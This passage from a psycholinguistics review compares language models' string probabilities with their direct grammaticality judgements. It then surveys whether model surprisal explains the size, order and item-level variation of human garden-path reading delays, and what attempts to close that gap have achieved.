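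In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) turned each of the 80 sentences into a minimal pair and compared probabilities in davinci2 and davinci3. The models now scored at or near the maximum on every construction except sentences with clauses nested inside one another, where people had scored only 47%. Differences in surprisal also correlated with the share of people who accepted a sentence, at −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. These correlations may partly reflect the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, since the 80 items included both, and they don't show that the models track finer differences among sentences of the same kind.

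Hu and colleagues also questioned the grammaticality labels. Dentella's team had labelled "Gary still perhaps drives to work" and similar sentences ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted them. The tasks differed too, because people pressed one of two keys while the models could reply freely. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same two-way choice, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but davinci2. The two GPT-3 models still performed near chance, but the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored people even when graded by Dentella's labels.

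Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this held people and models to different standards, because people had judged single sentences while the models were scored on comparisons. If probability reflects grammaticality, they argued, some cutoff should separate good sentences from bad ones. The best possible cutoff classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, hardly better than when the models were asked for a judgement. The critics later found that 55 to 61% were classified correctly for 13 open models. They also suspected that GPT-4 did well because the test sentences were already online.

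In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu and colleagues replied that no probability cutoff should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. A language model gives every string some probability, and grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long, so any ungrammatical sentence is more probable than infinitely many grammatical ones. Content also affects probability, as GPT-2's preference for the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" showed.

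The cutoff objection therefore fails as an argument that models lack grammar, but the critics are right that people can judge a sentence on its own and that its raw probability is no substitute for that judgement. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) offers a possible solution. It describes a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, that identified grammatical sentences better than probabilities did, with or without a matched sentence for comparison. A probe trained on English also worked on other languages. Probabilities were better at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, as we would expect if the probe had picked out grammar. A probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the model uses it.

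In response to the argument that models fail only because they don't understand the question, Dentella and colleagues wrote that if critics must excuse models from any test that works for people, nothing could ever refute the claim of human-like ability. It is fair to expect anyone who makes that claim to accept tests that could refute it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues, however, that researchers need to justify holding models to human standards and should allow for competence that differs from ours.

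Much of this debate doesn't apply to syntactic preferences. A preference is a comparison, so it needs no cutoff, and asking whether a sentence is grammatical can't show which of two grammatical structures a model prefers. Questions can, however, test how a model interprets a whole sentence, which next-word probabilities reveal only indirectly. Researchers have therefore used questions to study relative-clause attachment in six languages and the misreadings that remain after garden-path sentences, but questions can't show at which word difficulty arises.

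### Newer and larger models

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, repeated the comparison on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using 1,048 minimal pairs and eight wordings of the question. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when their probabilities were read, while those with 70 billion or more did better when asked for a judgement. Hu and Levy's finding that reading probabilities works better was therefore partly due to the models they tested in 2023.

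Their other finding, that the methods measure different things, was confirmed. Both methods were mostly right, so they would agree on most pairs even if their errors were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was about 0.25, and the two methods mostly failed on different sentences.

Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers report its own probabilities. If they do, the answers should match that model's probabilities better than those of a very similar model, such as the same network trained from another random start. They found no such advantage. A model's answers contain information about grammar, but they don't seem to be a readout of the probabilities it uses to produce text.

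Jennifer Hu is an author of most of the work in favour of probabilities, so results from other researchers are useful. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, tested ten open models on 67 types of English minimal pair, with 3,000 pairs of each type. The base models averaged 76.8% by probability and 76.7% on yes/no questions, but the two methods differed widely on some constructions. With common words, probabilities were right on 96% of pairs in one set of long-distance dependencies, against 76% for questions. On verbs that can or can't drop their object, probabilities were right on 67% of pairs and questions on 87%.

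White and Arase counted an answer as correct if "Yes" was more probable after the grammatical sentence than after the ungrammatical one. A general bias towards "yes" cancels out under this rule. Dentella and colleagues used a harder test, which required a "yes" to the grammatical sentence and a "no" to the ungrammatical one. White and Arase's newer scores therefore don't show that the bias has gone.

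Prompt wording also affects the judgements of recent commercial models. Goldberg, Rakshit and Hu found that GPT-4o's judgements could match those of naive speakers or experts, depending on how the prompt framed the task. Researchers who report that a model agrees with people therefore need to specify which people and which prompt they used.

### What instruction tuning changes

White and Arase also tested three large models before and after instruction tuning. The table gives the percentage of pairs each got right.

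| Model | By probability, base | By probability, tuned | Yes/no question, base | Yes/no question, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 77.4 | 58.9 | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75.3 | 76.4 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.6 | 75.2 | 85.9 | 87.2 |

Tuning improved the answers of all three models. Its effect on the results from probabilities ranged from a slight improvement in Llama to a collapse in Gemma, which had the best answers in the study but by far the worst results from probabilities. Gemma's good answers make it unlikely that tuning removed its knowledge of grammar. White and Arase suggest that after tuning, the probability of a sentence presented on its own partly reflects how well it suits a dialogue with a user.

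A model that is better at judging sentences isn't necessarily a better model of how people read. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's surprisals improve predictions of human reading times over those based on word length and frequency. They tested 26 models, seven of them instruction-tuned, on reading times for continuous text from one eye-tracking dataset and one self-paced reading dataset.

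Tuning had no consistent effect on how well models predicted reading times. It tended to hurt the LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 models and to help the Falcon models somewhat. Among large base models, those that predict text better are known to predict reading times worse. Tuned models are worse at predicting text, so by this trend they should predict reading times better, but in 32 of 34 comparisons they did worse than the trend implied. The best predictors of reading times were among the smallest base models, such as the smallest GPT-2.

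One cause is that a tuned model may assign high probability to a reply like "Sure, here is my answer" at the start of a sentence, so Kuribayashi and colleagues had to leave out each sentence's first word. They also speculate that training on curated answers distorts the statistics a model learned from ordinary text. Nobody could test this by removing parts of the tuning data one at a time, because the developers had not published it.

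Prompts helped a little. Telling a tuned model to complete the sentence in a grammatically simple way usually gave a better match to reading times than telling it to use complex grammar, but no prompt made a tuned model match reading times as well as the best small base models. Asking models directly which words in a sentence would take people longest to read worked worst. Their rankings correlated with real reading times at between −0.04 and 0.12, while surprisals from the same models correlated at 0.16 to 0.32.

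Later evidence outside syntax is consistent with this. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) compared surprisal with human ratings of how novel a metaphor is. Instruction tuning weakened the match between the two, except in Llama models on metaphors from real texts.

### Which models allow both methods

To compare two sentences by probability, a researcher needs the model's probabilities for the words in those sentences, but commercial interfaces are built to return words the model generates. OpenAI once supplied both, but it removed the option for its last suitable GPT-3.5 model two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. It already withheld probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the *PNAS* reanalysis could test GPT-4 only by asking it for judgements. In 2025, Song and colleagues wrote that most commercial models still gave no access to these probabilities, and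 they studied only open models. White and Arase also used only open models, ten in all, in 2026.

Partial access to a model's probabilities is of limited use. Kuribayashi and colleagues could calculate surprisal for the GPT-3 models, but not the measures that need the whole distribution over possible next words. An interface that lists only the few most likely next words would fail especially on garden-path sentences, because hardly anyone expects the critical word. Claims about the syntactic preferences of commercial chatbots therefore rest mostly on their answers to questions, while tests of surprisal theory need open models, preferably base models.

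## Do language models find garden-path sentences hard where people do?

Garden-path sentences are a demanding test of surprisal theory. Their critical word is improbable because of the structure it requires, and it delays readers far longer than most improbable words do. Language models assign this word higher surprisal in garden-path sentences than in unambiguous ones, but when researchers convert the extra surprisal into reading time, it usually accounts for only a small part of the human delay.

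### Three types built from the same words

These examples of the three standard English types come from one of Huang and colleagues' matched sets. Adding the words or comma in brackets removes the ambiguity.

| Type | Sentence | What readers first assume | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative | The girl (who was) fed the lamb remained calm | The girl gave the lamb food | Somebody served the girl lamb, and she remained calm |
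| Clause complement | The girl found (that) the lamb remained calm | The girl came across the lamb | The girl discovered that the lamb was still calm |
| Intransitive verb | When the girl attacked(,) the lamb remained calm | The girl attacked the lamb | The girl attacked, and meanwhile the lamb stayed calm |

All three sentences at first seem to say that the girl is doing something to the lamb. Then the reader reaches "remained", which needs a subject. In the reduced-relative sentence, the subject is the girl, and "fed the lamb" is a shortened relative clause describing her. In the other two, the subject is the lamb, which readers had taken for an object.

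The clause-complement and intransitive-verb types therefore mislead readers in the same way, yet psycholinguists have long reported that the intransitive-verb type is harder. The reanalysis account can explain this by assuming that the intransitive-verb structure is harder to repair. Surprisal theory can explain it only if the missing comma lowers the probability of "remained" by a larger factor than the missing "that" does. Researchers can test this with a language model's probabilities.

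### From bits to milliseconds

Under surprisal theory, each extra bit of surprisal slows a reader by the same amount in every sentence. If so, researchers can measure the slowdown per bit in ordinary sentences and use it to predict how long a garden path should delay people. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) tested neural language models this way in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, using a method they had introduced in 2018.

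They began with a rough calculation from published figures. One study had found that each extra bit of surprisal adds about 4 milliseconds in self-paced reading, and another had measured a 70-millisecond delay for intransitive-verb garden paths. To explain that delay, surprisal at the critical word would have to be 70 / 4 = 17.5 bits higher in the ambiguous sentence, so the word would have to be about 185,000 times less probable there.

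The method has two steps. The first is a regression on reading times for filler sentences, the ordinary sentences that participants read in the same session as the garden paths. It estimates how many milliseconds each bit adds, after controlling for word length, frequency and position. Because difficulty with a word in self-paced reading also slows reading of the words after it, the regression estimates separate slopes for the word itself and for each of the next three words.

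For GRNN, the Wikipedia-trained LSTM from the earlier tests, a word's surprisal had no reliable effect on its own reading time. Each bit added 1.10 milliseconds to the next word, 0.37 to the second and 0.39 to the third. The predicted contribution of surprisal to the reading time of word i is therefore:

1.10 × S(wᵢ₋₁) + 0.37 × S(wᵢ₋₂) + 0.39 × S(wᵢ₋₃)

In the second step, the researcher applies this formula to the ambiguous and unambiguous versions of a garden-path sentence and subtracts one result from the other. If the critical word has 4 more bits of surprisal in the ambiguous version and all other surprisals are equal, the formula predicts a delay of 4.4 milliseconds on the next word, 1.5 on the second and 1.6 on the third, about 7.4 in total.

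The real figures for reduced-relative sentences are close to those in this example. Timkey and colleagues report that GPT-2's surprisal is about 4 bits higher in the ambiguous version. At roughly 2 milliseconds of reading time per bit, they predict a delay of about 8 milliseconds. People took more than 300 milliseconds longer over the critical word and the two words after it.

Adjusting the slope can't close a gap of this size. At 4 milliseconds per bit, the prediction would be only 16 milliseconds. At 2 milliseconds per bit, a delay of 300 milliseconds would require 150 extra bits, so the critical word would have to be about 10⁴⁵ times less probable without "who was" than with it.

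van Schijndel and Linzen had found a shortfall even though their human effects were much smaller. They used reading times from two earlier experiments, in which the average delay per word was 28 milliseconds for intransitive-verb sentences, 22 for reduced relatives and 15 for clause complements. They tested GRNN and a second LSTM that they trained on soap-opera dialogue, in case Wikipedia's long sentences had made rare structures too familiar to GRNN. Both models predicted delays for all three types, and all the delays were too short.

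The shortfall was small for clause complements, moderate for reduced relatives and very large for intransitive verbs. This unevenness matters more than the average, because an error in the estimated milliseconds per bit would scale the predictions for all three types by the same factor. An estimate high enough to fit the clause complements would still be too low for the other two.

### A benchmark with 2,000 readers

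In that test, 224 people had read two of the types and a different 73 had read the third, so the researchers could not reliably rank the three by difficulty. They also had too little data to compare individual sentences. Huang and colleagues designed the Syntactic Ambiguity Processing Benchmark to overcome both problems.

Each of their 2,000 participants read 92 sentences by self-paced reading. Forty were fillers from a corpus of natural text. The other 52 were four sentences from each of 13 conditions, which formed seven contrasts. The researchers used only four per condition because people get used to a construction after meeting it several times. Between 220 and 440 people read each test sentence.

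The table gives the average delay on the word after the critical one, where most of the effects were largest. The range is the 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true delay, given the data and the statistical model. For the two attachment contrasts, the delay is relative to a sentence in which the relative clause could describe either noun.

| Contrast | Example of the harder version | Human delay | 95% interval |
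|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced-relative garden path | The girl fed the lamb remained… | 202 ms | 179 to 224 |
| Intransitive-verb garden path | When the girl attacked the lamb remained… | 150 ms | 117 to 184 |
| Clause-complement garden path | The girl found the lamb remained… | 64 ms | 34 to 92 |
| Agreement error | Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops… | 57 ms | 45 to 70 |
| High attachment | Janet charmed the executive of the assistants who decides… | 27 ms | 16 to 36 |
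| Low attachment | Janet charmed the executives of the assistant who decides… | No reliable delay | Includes 0 |
| Object relative clause | The bus driver that the kids followed… | No reliable delay | Includes 0 |

Two of the grammatical garden paths delayed people much longer than the agreement error did, even though the sentence with the error has no grammatical reading. For object relative clauses, a delay appeared one word later, at the verb.

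Huang and colleagues then ran the two-step method with GRNN and the smallest GPT-2. Both models predicted a delay in the right place for most of the contrasts. The exception was the object relative clause, where they predicted faster reading.

The models predicted much shorter delays than people showed. For the reduced-relative garden path, GRNN predicted a delay of 6.6 milliseconds and GPT-2 predicted 7.1, but the human delay was 31 times GRNN's prediction and 28 times GPT-2's. The human delay was about 10 times the prediction for clause complements, 7 times for agreement errors and 5 times for high attachment.

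These ratios depend partly on the analysis. Yoshida and colleagues used the same reading times but averaged them over participants, excluded anything above 3 seconds, and corrected for the problem of spaces between tokens. They found that GPT-2 accounted for about 7% of the human delay for reduced relatives, 19% for clause complements and 15% for intransitive verbs. The 7% is about double the share that Huang and colleagues' figures imply. Log-transforming the reading times shrank the human effects considerably but did not change Huang and colleagues' conclusions.

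The ratios also depend on the human experiment. The garden-path effect for reduced relatives averaged 22 milliseconds per word in the earlier study but was more than 100 in the benchmark. Huang and colleagues suggest that their effects are larger because each participant saw few sentences of any one kind. The "thirtyfold" underestimate therefore applies to one construction in one experiment, but the models' predictions were too small in both experiments.

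### The order of difficulty

People found the reduced relatives hardest, then the intransitive verbs, then the clause complements. The benchmark was the first to establish this ranking of all three with matched sentences. Neither model gave a clear ranking, because the credible intervals of its three predicted delays overlapped in Huang and colleagues' analysis.

In other analyses, ordinary language models also fail to reproduce the human order. Yoshida and colleagues found that GPT-2 predicted the longest delay for intransitive verbs, followed by reduced relatives and clause complements. Van Schijndel and Linzen's LSTMs predicted a longer delay for clause complements than for intransitive verbs, the reverse of the human result. This disagreement suggests that the models' ranking is unstable, which is unsurprising because the predicted delays are all within a few milliseconds of one another.

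The wrong ranking is a harder problem for surprisal theory than the underestimated delays. If the models had ranked the types correctly and only predicted delays that were too short, a steeper slope between surprisal and reading time for rare structures might have been enough. *An information-theoretic model of shallow and deep language comprehension* (2024) does reproduce the relative size of the benchmark's three garden-path effects, using a different kind of model. In that model, reading time depends on the relative strength of competing interpretations, which reflects both prior expectations and how closely each interpretation fits the words. A theory based on probabilities can therefore get the order right, but this doesn't show that next-word surprisal is enough.

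### Which sentences are hardest

The benchmark was also large enough to compare individual sentences. Every intransitive-verb item delayed people, but the longest delay was more than four times the shortest. Only about two thirds of the clause-complement items had an effect distinguishable from zero, though some of those delayed people by as much as 100 milliseconds. Neither the plausibility of the misleading phrase nor how often the verb takes an object fully explained these differences.

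The differences were consistent, however, with noise ceilings above 0.8 for all three types, so a good model could have predicted most of the pattern. Surprisal accounted for about half of what was predictable for the clause complements, and less for the other two types. Even half is a generous estimate, given how the team calculated the ceiling. For the garden paths, adding surprisal generally improved predictions over the baseline. For high attachment, agreement errors and object relative clauses, the models explained very little.

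Relative to the average effect, the models' predictions varied from sentence to sentence about as much as the human delays did. But the models often predicted the larger delays for the wrong sentences, and rescaling the predictions could not correct this. Surprisal therefore accounts for some of the differences in difficulty between garden-path sentences, but it misses at least half of those that are consistent across groups of readers.

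### Beyond self-paced reading

The maze task largely avoids the spillover that the two-step method has to reconstruct. In *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans*, Wilcox, Vani and Levy (2021) used it to test people on 16 sets of sentences, with 20 to 25 items per set and 30 participants per item. They compared the results with those of JRNN, GRNN, GPT-2 and the tree-building RNNG.

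Fifteen of the sets compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. In the maze, neither option fits at the critical word of an ungrammatical sentence, so participants can't know which to choose. Wilcox and colleagues therefore replaced the wrong option with a non-word at these points and told participants to choose the English word. They did the same at about a quarter of the other positions so that the non-words would not reveal which words were critical.

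The remaining set used Futrell and colleagues' crossed design to test reduced-relative garden paths like "The artist painted a portrait was impressed with the work". The sentence should be easier if "painted" is replaced with "that was painted", or with "drawn", which cannot be a main verb. Adding "that was" should also help less before "drawn" than before "painted". For most items, all four models and the average human response times followed these predictions.

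Across the 16 sets, the models preferred the expected version about as consistently as people responded faster to it. Three models also tended to do well on the same sets as people, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.71, while GRNN's correlation was 0.45 and not statistically significant. But these scores count any difference in the right direction as a full success, however small. When Wilcox and colleagues converted bits into milliseconds, the predicted delays were systematically too short.

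The maze result makes two simple explanations for the shortfall less plausible. Spillover in self-paced reading can't be the whole cause, since the maze has little spillover. The cause also can't be that the linear relation between surprisal and time breaks down for very improbable words, at least in this task, because earlier maze data showed that the relation continues beyond 20 bits.

Eye tracking gives a more favourable result for part of the reading process. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (2026), Timkey, Huang and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 368 people reading the benchmark's materials. They compared this reading data with 409 sets of surprisals from several kinds of model, including GPT-2, LSTMs, RNNGs and the Pythia transformers, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

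The team separated the occasions when readers moved on from a word from those when they jumped back. When readers moved on, ambiguous garden paths slowed them by 17 milliseconds at the critical word and 16 at the next one, averaged over the three types. GPT-2's surprisals predicted a slowdown of 12 milliseconds at each word. The human and predicted intervals overlap, so the predicted slowdown is close to the right size here. One clear exception was the word after the critical one in reduced relatives, where people slowed by 33 milliseconds and GPT-2 predicted 11.

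The models no longer matched readers when readers went back to earlier words. Readers were 92% more likely to jump back from the critical word in the ambiguous version than in the unambiguous one, while the largest increase any model predicted was 8%. When readers did jump back, they took 313 milliseconds longer to get past the critical word and 584 milliseconds longer to get past the next one. No model predicted more than 29 milliseconds at either word. In self-paced reading the earlier words are hidden, so a confused reader can only wait, and a single delay combines processes that eye tracking can partly separate.

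The number of models also makes it unlikely that the earlier studies simply chose poor ones. Larger models with more training data consistently predicted smaller garden-path effects, which made them less like people. Yoshida and colleagues found the same among three sizes of GPT-2, with the smallest predicting the longest delays. Both studies appeared in 2026 but used open models that are several years old, the largest with 12 billion parameters, so they do not directly test the models of 2025 and 2026. The trend gives no reason to expect those models to predict longer delays.

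The next table grades the results for ordinary language models by the four standards of a match. A dash means the experiment did not rank the three types or compare individual garden-path items.

| Experiment | Direction | Order of the three types | Size | Individual items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading, 2021 (297 people) | Yes | No | Too small, by varying amounts | – |
| Maze task, 2021 | Yes, for most items | – | Too small | – |
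| Benchmark, self-paced reading (2,000 people) | Yes | No | Too small, by a factor of up to about 30 | In part, about half at best |
| Eye tracking, 2026 (368 people) | Mostly | – | About right when readers move on, far too small when they go back | – |

### Languages other than English

All of these comparisons used English sentences, so their conclusions apply only to English. Timkey and colleagues limit their claim about well-calibrated expectations to the English models they tested, and Yoshida and colleagues leave other languages for future work.

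The first half of the method, which links surprisal to reading time, has support in other languages. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, used models trained on one language and models trained on several to test whether surprisal predicts reading time across five language families, and whether the relation is linear. They conclude that their results are the most robust evidence so far for this link across languages. But they did not use matched garden-path sentences, and in English, surprisal can fit reading times well in ordinary text and still fail badly on garden paths.

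Translating the benchmark would not fill the gap, because each of its three ambiguities depends on a detail of English. "Fed" misleads readers because it is both a past tense and a participle, "found the lamb remained" because English speakers can leave out "that", and "attacked the lamb" because the writer has left out a comma. German requires a comma after an opening clause. In languages that mark subjects and objects with different endings, the form of "lamb" would often show at once that it was not an object. Researchers would have to find the temporary ambiguities that each language allows and collect reading times from enough people to measure how long each one delays them.

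## Why do models underestimate the difficulty, and can the gap be closed?

The delays that language models predict for garden-path sentences are much too short, and Yoshida and colleagues give two possible explanations. The models may give the critical word a higher probability than readers do, or the delay may include work that surprisal does not measure, such as reanalysis. In the second case, even a model that matched readers' expectations exactly would predict too short a delay.

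Independent evidence gives some reason to doubt the models' probabilities. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Andrés Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared the probabilities of three small models with the words people had supplied to complete about 3,000 sentences. The highest correlation was 0.45, and the models agreed with people least about improbable words. Some of that disagreement comes from the human data, since few people supply any particular rare word. But the critical word of a garden-path sentence is improbable by design, so the models' estimates for it are among the hardest to trust.

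Researchers can't measure a reader's probabilities directly, so they have changed either the models or the quantity they calculate from them, and checked whether the predicted delays grow to match those of human readers.

### Counting structural surprise separately

A word can be unexpected for reasons unrelated to syntax. "Microbes" is improbable almost everywhere because it is rare, even where the sentence requires a plural noun. "Trying" is common, but it is improbable after "girls" in "girls trying to save up" because it begins a shortened relative clause. Ordinary surprisal combines both kinds of unexpectedness. If unexpected structure slows people more per bit than an unexpected word does, using a single conversion rate from bits to milliseconds will underestimate the difficulty of garden-path sentences.

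Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022), in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, separated the two with supertags, which are labels for the way a word combines with its neighbours. "Gathered" has one supertag in "The squirrels gathered near the tree", where it takes no object, and another in "The squirrels gathered a few acorns". The researchers trained four LSTMs to predict the next word and also to label each word with its supertag. From these two abilities they calculated how probable each supertag was before the word arrived, by averaging over all the words that might have come next. Since a word's supertag can remain uncertain after the reader has seen it, they averaged over that uncertainty as well:

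syntactic surprisal = −log Σ P(supertag before the word) × P(supertag after the word)

The sum is over all supertags. The measure had almost no correlation with word frequency in ordinary sentences (−0.02), so it did not simply track rare words.

The team then repeated the usual conversion from bits to milliseconds on the benchmark of 2,000 readers, using ordinary surprisal, syntactic surprisal, both or neither. At the critical word of reduced-relative sentences, syntactic surprisal alone predicted a delay about 3 milliseconds longer than ordinary surprisal alone, and using both added about 1 millisecond more. The gains for the other two sentence types were smaller. Every version still predicted delays only about a tenth as long as the observed ones.

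Arehalli and colleagues conclude that models give syntax too little weight. They suggest this is because a model only has to predict words, while a reader has to understand the sentence. But correcting the imbalance closes the gap by only a few milliseconds out of hundreds, so the imbalance can't be the main cause.

### Larger models, other designs and more text

In the eye-tracking study by Timkey and colleagues, the gap was wider for larger models and for those trained on more text. Differences in design did not close it either. Some models randomly lost part of the preceding text, to imitate human memory, but they were no better than the others at predicting how often readers jump back or how long they spend rereading.

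Larger models also fit the reading of ordinary text worse, a pattern that researchers call inverse scaling. Earlier work had found that models which predicted text better also predicted reading times better, but Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler showed in 2023 that this holds only up to a point. According to the summary of their result in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026), the fit improved until a model had trained on about 2 billion words and then declined. Larger models are especially good at predicting rare nouns and adjectives, so they give these words low surprisal, and people take longer over them than the models predict. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese reading, reports a related bias, in which larger models predict too little time for names and too much for function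 words.

*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) reports that the pattern remains when the models' training data no longer includes the passages that people read in the experiments. This tests whether large models' surprisals are too low because the models have already seen those passages. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the finding from reading times to brain scans.

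*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) partly defends large models. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and researchers normally take probabilities from the last one. They can also calculate them from the middle layers, and in large models these probabilities still match human reading times well. Timkey and colleagues doubt that this would help with garden paths, because surprisal from early layers fits the early stages of reading better, but the large gap is in rereading, which comes later.

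Michaelov and Levy propose that reading times for ordinary text depend mostly on very local word statistics. They note that readers' eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, while the brain response associated with activating a word's representations begins only about 300 milliseconds after the word appears. The eyes may therefore often move on before the reader has fully combined the previous words.

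To test this, the two researchers used eye-tracking data from 470 people and estimated each word's probability from raw counts in text collections of up to trillions of tokens. A word's overall frequency, or its probability given only the word before, correlated best with reading times, and probabilities based on longer contexts correlated progressively less well. The researchers also found that the Pythia models' surprisals matched reading times best at about the point in training when the models' predictions most resembled these simple count-based estimates.

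This may explain inverse scaling, but it can't correct the garden-path predictions. In all three types of garden-path sentence, the two words before "remained" are "the lamb" in both the ambiguous and the unambiguous version. A model that used only the previous two words would give "remained" the same probability in both and predict no garden-path effect. Michaelov and Levy say they do not aim to explain every effect of context, and that ordinary text is seldom written around points of special difficulty.

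### Limiting the number of parses

A parse is one way of assigning structure to the words so far. After "The girl fed the lamb", one parse makes "fed" the main verb and another makes it part of a shortened relative clause. Readers may be able to keep only a few parses in mind. If they have already dropped the correct one when they reach "remained", the word will be far less expected for them than for a model that has kept every parse.

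Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this idea with recurrent neural network grammars, the models that build an explicit tree while they predict words. In these models, the probability of the next word is an average over parses:

P(next word) = Σ P(next word | parse) × P(parse | words so far)

There are far too many possible parses to list, so the program keeps only the k most probable ones after each word. This is a beam search, and k is the width of the beam. Raising k from 1 to 1,000 takes the model from a single parse to something closer to the full set.

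Suppose, using invented figures, that the main-verb parse has a probability of 0.9 and gives "remained" a probability of 1 in 4,096, while the relative-clause parse has a probability of 0.1 and gives it a probability of 1 in 32. The weighted average is about 1 in 300, a surprisal of 8.2 bits, and nearly all of that probability comes from the unlikely but correct parse. Without that parse, the surprisal rises to 12 bits. At the benchmark's rate of about 2 milliseconds per bit, the extra 3.8 bits would add less than 8 milliseconds.

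The researchers trained 20 such models and varied k from 1 to 1,000. Garden-path effects were largest when k was between 2 and 10, and they shrank as the beam grew wider, as the hypothesis predicts. They were smallest at k = 1, because the single parse was often so poor that the critical word fitted badly in the unambiguous sentence too, leaving little difference between the versions. Even the largest effects were far smaller than the human ones.

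To find the largest effects that any such limit could produce, the team started with 1,000 parses for each ambiguous sentence and removed by hand every parse that allowed the correct reading, so the model was certain to go down the garden path. The predicted effects grew again but remained far too small for all three types. When the team instead made sure that the model always considered a correct parse, the effects shrank.

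The hand-sorted test shows that the problem lies in the probability each parse gives to the next word. If the girl is feeding the lamb, "remained" is ungrammatical, and a reader committed to that parse should be very surprised by it. The network's estimate for "remained" on that parse is low, but not low enough. A different method of choosing parses would not help, because it could change only which parses the model considers.

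Surprisals from the beams that gave the largest garden-path effects predicted the reading of ordinary sentences less well than those from wider beams, though there was little improvement beyond about 25 parses. This is another problem for the idea of a fixed human limit, because the same beam should best describe a reader with one fixed capacity in both kinds of sentence.

### Measuring the change in belief about structure

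All of these repairs still predict delay from how improbable the latest word or its supertag is. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, by Alan Zhou, Miloš Stanojević and John Hale, instead predicts it from how much a word changes the reader's beliefs about the sentence's structure. Hale's 2001 paper began surprisal theory.

The proposal builds on a way of dividing surprisal into two parts:

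surprisal of a word = change in belief about structure + surprisal left once the structure is taken into account

"The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" have the same structure, so the last word changes beliefs about structure by a similar amount in each. "Table" has much higher surprisal because it is an odd thing to chase. Zhou and colleagues keep only the change in beliefs about structure.

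They also argue that the supertag method measures the wrong thing. If two supertags are equally likely both before and after a word arrives, nothing has changed, but the formula gives a syntactic surprisal of 1 bit. A model that labels one word at a time also can't relabel earlier words, and in a garden path the word whose role changes is usually an earlier one, such as "fed".

If the change is measured by relative entropy, it can never be larger than the word's surprisal, so it may seem an unlikely way to predict longer delays. But the regression can give it a different rate in milliseconds, and the team also tried a broader family of measures, called Rényi divergences:

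D = (1 / (α − 1)) × log Σ p × (p / q)^(α − 1)

In this formula, q is the probability of a structure before the word, p is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all structures. Relative entropy is the limit as α approaches 1. Larger values of α give more weight to structures whose probability has risen sharply. If a word shifts the probabilities of two structures from 90:10 to 10:90, the change is 2.5 bits by relative entropy, 3.0 bits with α = 2, and close to 3.2 bits when α is very large.

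The team obtained these probabilities by training a parser that sees the words so far and blanks for the remaining ones. This resembles the benchmark's self-paced reading task, in which dashes showed participants how many words were still to come. The parser gives a probability to every possible tree for a sentence of that length, and the team compared these probabilities before and after each word.

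Unlike ordinary surprisal and syntactic surprisal, their measure ranked the three types in the human order of difficulty. It also kept the right order when the team estimated the conversion rate only from ordinary sentences. Its predicted delays were longer than those of the other measures, especially with large values of α, but they were still shorter than the human delays, even when the team estimated the rate from the garden-path sentences themselves.

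Within each type, the measure was no better than its rivals at predicting which sentences people find hardest. The researchers explain that sentences of the same type have nearly the same structures before and after the critical word, so the measure varies little among them. The correct ranking of the types is encouraging but not strong evidence by itself, because three types can be ranked in only six ways, and in preliminary tests other kinds of tree and other measures often failed to match the human pattern.

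### Training a model on reading times

Yoshida and colleagues tested whether any language model's surprisals could predict the human delays. They fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on a small, specialised set of data to adjust its probabilities until its surprisals did.

Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting the next word. Here the researchers rewarded it for predicting reading times. For each batch of sentences, a regression first estimated how many milliseconds a bit adds, using only words outside the critical region. The researchers applied the same rate to all the words, including the critical ones, and compared the predictions with the real reading times. The training then changed the network to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

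loss = average of (real time − predicted time)² + λ × (change in the regression rates since the start)²

The number λ sets how strongly the loss penalises a change in the rates. In preliminary tests without this penalty, the network lowered the surprisal of ordinary words. This raised the number of milliseconds predicted per bit of surprisal, so the predicted garden-path delays grew for the wrong reason.

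In each of 23 rounds, the researchers trained the model on the benchmark's garden-path sentences, setting aside one pair of each type for testing. They removed training pairs that shared an ambiguous verb, or any word in the critical region, with the test pairs, so the model could not succeed by memorising that people slow down at "remained" after "fed the lamb". The table shows how much of the human slowdown the smallest GPT-2 predicted for the test sentences, at the word after the critical one.

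| Type | Ordinary GPT-2 | Fine-tuned on all three types | Fine-tuned on this type only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative | 7% | 73% | 67% |
| Clause complement | 19% | 83% | 73% |
| Intransitive verb | 15% | 73% | 54% |

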